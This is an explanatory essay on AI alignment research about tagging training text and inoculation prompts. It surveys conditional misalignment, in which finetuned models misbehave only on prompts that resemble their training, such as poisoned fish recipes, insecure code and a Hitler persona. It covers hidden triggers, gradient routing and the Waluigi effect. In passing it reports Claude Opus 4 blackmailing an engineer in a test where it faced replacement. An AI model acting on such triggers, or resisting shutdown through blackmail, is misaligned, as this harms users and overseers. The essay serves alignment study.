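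In the most realistic trial, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning and then misbehaved more widely. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable reduced this wider misbehavior by 75 to 90% in tests without the instruction. Anthropic has started using the method to train Claude.

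### Prompts that resemble the tagged text

Without a tag, a model infers the kind of text from the wording, so a story-like prompt can outweigh a carefully chosen default. In the invented shutdown corpus, limiting fiction to an eighth of the untagged text lowers the default rate of resistance to 20%. But the mixture formula gives a rate of 66% for a prompt whose wording is sixteen times as common in fiction as in records.

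This is harmless if the user has asked for a thriller, but it can cause trouble when a real situation resembles the opening of one. For example, an AI agent with access to company email might find out that an engineer plans to replace it. Claude Opus 4's blackmail, described earlier, took place in a test scenario of this kind.

Dubiński and colleagues, including senior author Owain Evans of the research group Truthful AI, found a similar effect with recipes. They generated 3,000 fish recipes that each included a poisonous ingredient, and 3,000 ordinary recipes without fish. They finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous, then asked the models eight general questions, such as how to make money quickly, and a version of each that involved fish or the sea.

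The models gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but they sometimes did when the question involved the sea. The GPT-4o model trained on 20% poisonous recipes gave a bad answer 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time to one who wanted to make money in the maritime industry. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, published by Qureshi (2026), Evans describes one such answer, which suggested stealing cargo from ships. The training recipes had nothing to do with theft, so the model had learned something broader than giving poisonous recipes and applied it only to questions involving the sea.

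The researchers ran similar tests on models trained on insecure code. The table shows how often these models gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, and to the same questions when the prompt resembled the training examples.

| Finetuning data | Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt resembling the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversations | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
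| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful conversations | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversations | GPT-4.1 | At most 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful conversations | GPT-4o | Near 0% | 0.41% |

Dubiński and colleagues call this result conditional misalignment, meaning bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt resembles the setting in which the model learned it. In the first three rows, the only resemblance was an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as Python code.

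GPT-4o gave bad answers to code-like prompts almost as often when the data was 20% insecure code as when it was 90%. The formula for guessing tags suggests why. Adding conversations makes insecure code a smaller share of the data, but nearly all the data that looks like code is still insecure code, so a prompt that looks like code still points to it.

None of this training used tags, but fish served as one because it appeared in every poisonous recipe and in no safe one. If a developer had added an artificial tag to the poisonous recipes, the model could have told them apart by the tag or by the fish, and the training would not have determined which one it relied on. An untagged question about a fishing trip could still have produced a bad answer.

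One remedy would be to add untagged recipes for safe fish dishes. Fish would then no longer predict poison, but the tag still would. The equivalent for *2001* is untagged text in which an AI faces shutdown on a spaceship, or in an equally dramatic setting, and behaves well. Good-AI documents could serve this purpose if they match the tagged stories in subject, setting and style. Dubiński and colleagues didn't try this with their recipes, though the test would be informative and take little work.

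The last row of the table is more encouraging than the others. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, GPT-4o finetuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 65% of the time when the prompt suggested coding. In the new tests, training on ten thousand ordinary helpful conversations unrelated to code brought the rate down to 0.41%. GPT-4o without finetuning had a rate of zero, so some of the behaviour remained, mostly on two of the eight questions. Ordinary post-training might similarly remove most of what a model learned from tagged stories, but the effects of training on chats don't always carry over to other tasks. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that safety training on conversations eliminated misconduct in chat tests but left up to 70% of it in some tests where the model worked as an agent.

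### Conduct that stays in the model

Inoculated models provide the most direct evidence that prompts can still bring out unwanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that system prompts mentioning the security of the model's code could bring back the wider misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues later showed that harmless prompts could do it too. They finetuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a line calling the assistant malicious, and instructions to be honest or to seek the truth were among the prompts that later brought out bad answers. These prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

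In a more extreme case, researchers mixed 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography with 3,000 harmless examples. After ordinary finetuning, a model given the formatting instruction from those 90 examples identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time. An inoculation line about role-play reduced this to almost nothing in most runs. But when the researchers put the line back, the rate rose to nearly 100%, far higher than after ordinary finetuning.

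The triggers were also hard to predict. An instruction that meant the opposite of the inoculation line could bring the character back, and so could unrelated instructions that shared only a few words with it. One of these instructions had no effect in some training runs and produced the character 90% of the time in others. A second inoculation line, about how to answer personal questions, worked much better, and only prompts very close to it restored the character.

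*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* offers a partial explanation. Prompts were more likely to bring back the suppressed behaviour when they produced internal activations similar to those produced by the inoculation line. Similar wording was a less complete predictor, so a developer can't find all the triggers just by looking for paraphrases of that line.

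The separation is still useful despite these results. If one prompt in a hundred contains a cue, and the model misbehaves on 20% of those, the overall rate is 0.2%, compared with 20% if it misbehaved that often on every prompt. For most users that is a large difference. But Evans told Qureshi that with a billion people using a chatbot every month, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of serious misalignment would affect many of them. The misbehaviour may also be concentrated in the situations where it does most damage. Few prompts tell an AI agent that someone is about to shut it down, but those are the ones where a developer most wants to avoid behaviour like HAL's.

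A developer can also block the tag itself. The software can delete a reserved token from anything a user types and set its probability to zero when the model writes, as Korbak and colleagues did with their bad token. This is an advantage over inoculation lines in plain English, whose words also appear in ordinary prompts. The block fails once someone runs a copy of the weights with different software, and it doesn't block cues in the text itself, such as the row of email addresses that outweighed the good token in Korbak and colleagues' trial.

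Another reply is that a capable model has to represent bad conduct to recognise it. This reply has indirect support from the earlier trials in which some toxic or unsafe training text helped make models safer. So a model's knowledge of bad conduct isn't a fault in itself. The argument then returns to cues, because the concern is which prompts lead the model to act on that knowledge.

Some ways of training leave weaker triggers than others. Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 on incorrect trivia answers, with an inoculation line asking for wrong answers. The line later brought out broader misalignment 21.6% of the time when a different model had written the answers, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In the second case, similar or opposite lines had no effect. But when they repeated the comparison on two other models, training on the model's own answers helped only one of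 them.

Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. The researchers finetuned another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, on wrong answers from a model that reasoned before replying. The inoculation line brought out misalignment 6.3% of the time after training on the answers alone, and 3.1% after training on the reasoning as well. The researchers think the reasoning gives a harmless explanation for the wrong answer, such as that the user had asked for one.

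Neither is easy to apply to a novel. People wrote *2001*, and HAL's lines don't come with an explanation of why the model is learning to predict them. A developer could add a short note to such passages, but that would be closer to rewriting the corpus than to tagging it.

Two other proposals try to fix inoculation itself. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, the Center on Long-Term Risk argues against putting the same line on every example and claims that inoculating more selectively leaves narrower triggers and preserves more of the desired traits. *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting* suggests consistency training, which teaches a model to answer the same way with and without an added cue. Both ideas suit a tagged corpus, since a developer could leave good examples untagged and then train the model to ignore likely imitations of the tag.

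### Removing the conduct instead

If the worry is that any conduct left in a model can be reached, the natural alternative is to remove it. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues tested on stories about forests, makes removal possible by controlling where learning takes place. The model processes a document with all of its weights, as usual. When training updates them, each weight $\theta_k$ gets a mask $m_k$ that depends on the document $x$:

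$$\theta_k \leftarrow \theta_k - \eta\, m_k(x)\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_k}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. For a troubling document, the mask is 1 in a part of the network that the developer has set aside and 0 elsewhere. After training, the developer deletes that part. No prompt can then retrieve what was stored there, though someone with the weights could still teach it to the model again.

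A tag separates text through the model's input, so anything in the prompt that resembles the tag could bypass that separation. Gradient routing avoids this because it separates text in the model's weights, and a prompt can't restore weights that have been deleted. In some designs, it also works better when labelling misses some documents, because of the absorption described earlier.

If everything the model learns from *2001* goes into the removable part, deleting that part removes the model's knowledge of HAL along with any tendency to act like him, and the model can no longer discuss the novel well. The mask can't separate learning about a character from learning to act like it. A developer could keep two copies of the model, using the full one to watch for misconduct and the reduced one to serve the public. That would suit dangerous biology, which most users never need, better than science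 fiction, which many of them want to talk about.

Tan and colleagues suggest that inoculation alone might confine a trait to certain contexts, much as gradient routing confines it to certain weights, but they didn't test this. The gradient routing trials closest to this use were on very small models, so gradient routing's advantage over tags is still mostly theoretical.

### Who decides what gets a tag

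A developer who tags text as unreliable or harmful makes much the same judgement as one who deletes it, and must also choose what the model should do without a tag. A mistake does less harm, though, since wrongly tagged text stays in the corpus. Neutral tags can also postpone part of the judgement. A web address, for example, records where a page came from, and someone can decide later which addresses to put in a prompt.

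The judgement is most dangerous when a tag is meant to guide belief. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments, a tag that was right 95% of the time could outweigh the facts in the training answers. If a developer tagged a dissenting but correct medical paper as unreliable, a model might absorb less of it, and users could not easily tell. Publishing the rules for assigning tags would at least let outsiders check them. A developer who trains without tags also judges sources when deciding which sites to include and how often, but those judgements are harder to inspect.

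Some harm may not be visible in any one document. None of the 90 biographical answers was objectionable by itself. Evans explained to Qureshi that a filter could pass each one, but a model with enough general knowledge could recognise whom they described together. Similarly, a classifier for misconduct would not have flagged the odd tastes in art that led to emergent misalignment in Tan and colleagues' study. A tagger that works one document at a time would miss both problems.

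Wichers and colleagues point out a related limit, that a developer must know what behaviour to expect before writing a line that asks for it. But a vague description can sometimes be enough. Tan and colleagues built a dataset with 6,000 examples of insecure code, each marked by a special sequence of characters, and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. They began all 12,000 examples with the same line, which warned that the assistant was malicious when an unusual token appeared. This largely stopped the sequence from causing misalignment, even though the line didn't identify the token or the bad examples. A line that mentioned only malice, without the token, was much less effective. So the description could be incomplete as long as it was right about when the bad behaviour occurs.

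### The Waluigi effect

The remaining worry is that a favourable tag, or a new name for a good assistant, could strengthen the character it is supposed to exclude. Nardo's 2023 essay *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* claims that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to get the model to show the opposite. The effect is named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games.

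Nardo gives three explanations. Rules tend to appear in text near examples of people breaking them. For example, a forum that bans a subject probably has users who want to discuss it. Describing a character takes a lot of information, but once that is done, describing its opposite takes only a few reversals. And stories that introduce a hero usually also introduce a villain with contrasting traits.

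*Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, a reply to the essay, puts the second explanation in terms of a cost in bits,

$$S(X) = -\log_2 P(X),$$

where $P(X)$ is the probability that the model gives to a character $X$. If a villain has a probability of 1 in 1,024, it costs 10 bits to bring out. If the villain's probability rises to 1 in 8 once a prompt has described the matching hero, the cost falls to 3 bits. These numbers are invented, and neither essay measures the cost in a real model.

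The reply also narrows the claim. Many characters have no single opposite, since the opposite of a preacher could be an atheist, a satanist or a scientist. And if a model already knows a simple trait and its opposite from ordinary text, as with kindness and unkindness, describing the trait shouldn't make the opposite much easier to reach. On this argument, the effect should be strongest for elaborate invented characters. That is a slight concern for a specially named assistant with a long set of stories, but it matters little for a tag that means "good".

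Nardo goes further and conjectures that long conversations tend to end with the bad character in control. The argument is that a villain can pretend to be good, while a good character has no reason to act like a villain, so a single hostile reply reveals a villain even after many polite ones, which could never rule it out. The supporting evidence was a set of conversations in which Microsoft's Sydney became hostile and stayed that way.

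The argument leaves out that each polite reply lowers the odds that the character is hostile. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a character is secretly hostile, and that a hostile one shows it in 10% of its replies. After 20 polite replies, the chance that it is hostile has fallen to 0.6%. The probability that it shows hostility at some point in those 20 replies is 4.4%, and if the model predicts consistently, that probability can't exceed the original 5%, however long the conversation lasts. A user could still raise the odds by hinting that the character has a secret, and real models don't predict perfectly, but the theory alone doesn't imply a drift towards villainy.

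*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats the effect more formally. It represents a model's output as a combination of several personas and examines what happens to each persona when training constrains the combination. This can show that a mechanism is possible under certain assumptions, but not how often real training produces one.

The experiments provide little support for the effect. Tice and colleagues' good-AI documents improved the model's default behaviour and didn't make it consistently easier to corrupt with bad advice afterwards. The best evidence for the effect may be the inoculation trial in which an instruction that meant the opposite of the training line brought back the Hitler character. But unrelated instructions that shared a few words with the training line also brought it back, which suggests that similar wording mattered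 more than opposite meaning.

A developer who trains a model with both good and bad tags has deliberately created a short way to call up bad conduct, whether or not descriptions of good characters also make it easier to call up. It's safer to leave good text untagged and block the bad tag.

Nardo's argument about prompts is more relevant to tags. Writing in a prompt that a story is completely true doesn't make a model treat it as true, because the sentence is only more text, and text of that kind is often fiction. But a model has statistical evidence for relying on a tag if, in pretraining, the tag appeared only in front of documents that the developer had checked. The tag would lose this advantage if users could type it in front of anything and such text later entered the training data.

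### Testing near the boundary

The objection still holds for prompts that resemble the tagged text. A model can behave well without a tag and still misbehave when an ordinary prompt shares that text's subject, style or format, so a standard set of untagged questions isn't enough to test a model trained with tags. A better test would ask each question in two versions, one plain and one resembling the troubling documents, as Dubiński and colleagues did with the sea. For stories about AI, the second version might use a novel's style, a spaceship, or a set of tools and an approaching shutdown.

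Dubiński and colleagues warn that a tester without access to the bad training data is unlikely to guess the cues. A developer who tags has an advantage here over most testers, because the tags identify that data. The developer could train a classifier to tell tagged documents from untagged ones, use it to score how closely realistic prompts resemble the tagged documents, and plot the model's rate of misconduct against the score. If the rate stays flat, the tag has probably separated the conduct from the cues around it. If the rate rises with the score, the developer can see which kinds of untagged good examples to add. Comparing internal activations could help find prompts that the classifier misses.

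The tests also need a control for the changed prompt. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* examined seven inoculation setups and warns that a model can learn to show any trained trait, good or bad, only when the prompt resembles those used in training. Removing an inoculation line may therefore suppress the bad behaviour just because the prompt looks different. A tag could appear to work for the same reason. Researchers could train another model with an irrelevant tag and measure whether useful traits from the tagged text disappear along with the harmful ones.

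Detecting rare failures requires many samples. A model that misbehaves once in a thousand replies has a 90% chance of passing a test with 100 answers, and it takes about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of catching it once. Averages can also hide differences between questions. On one question in the insecure-code trials, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of bad data and then fell, although the average over all the questions kept rising. The same inoculation line left some training runs clean and others with strong triggers, so testing one trained model gives little evidence about whether the method is safe to use on the next.
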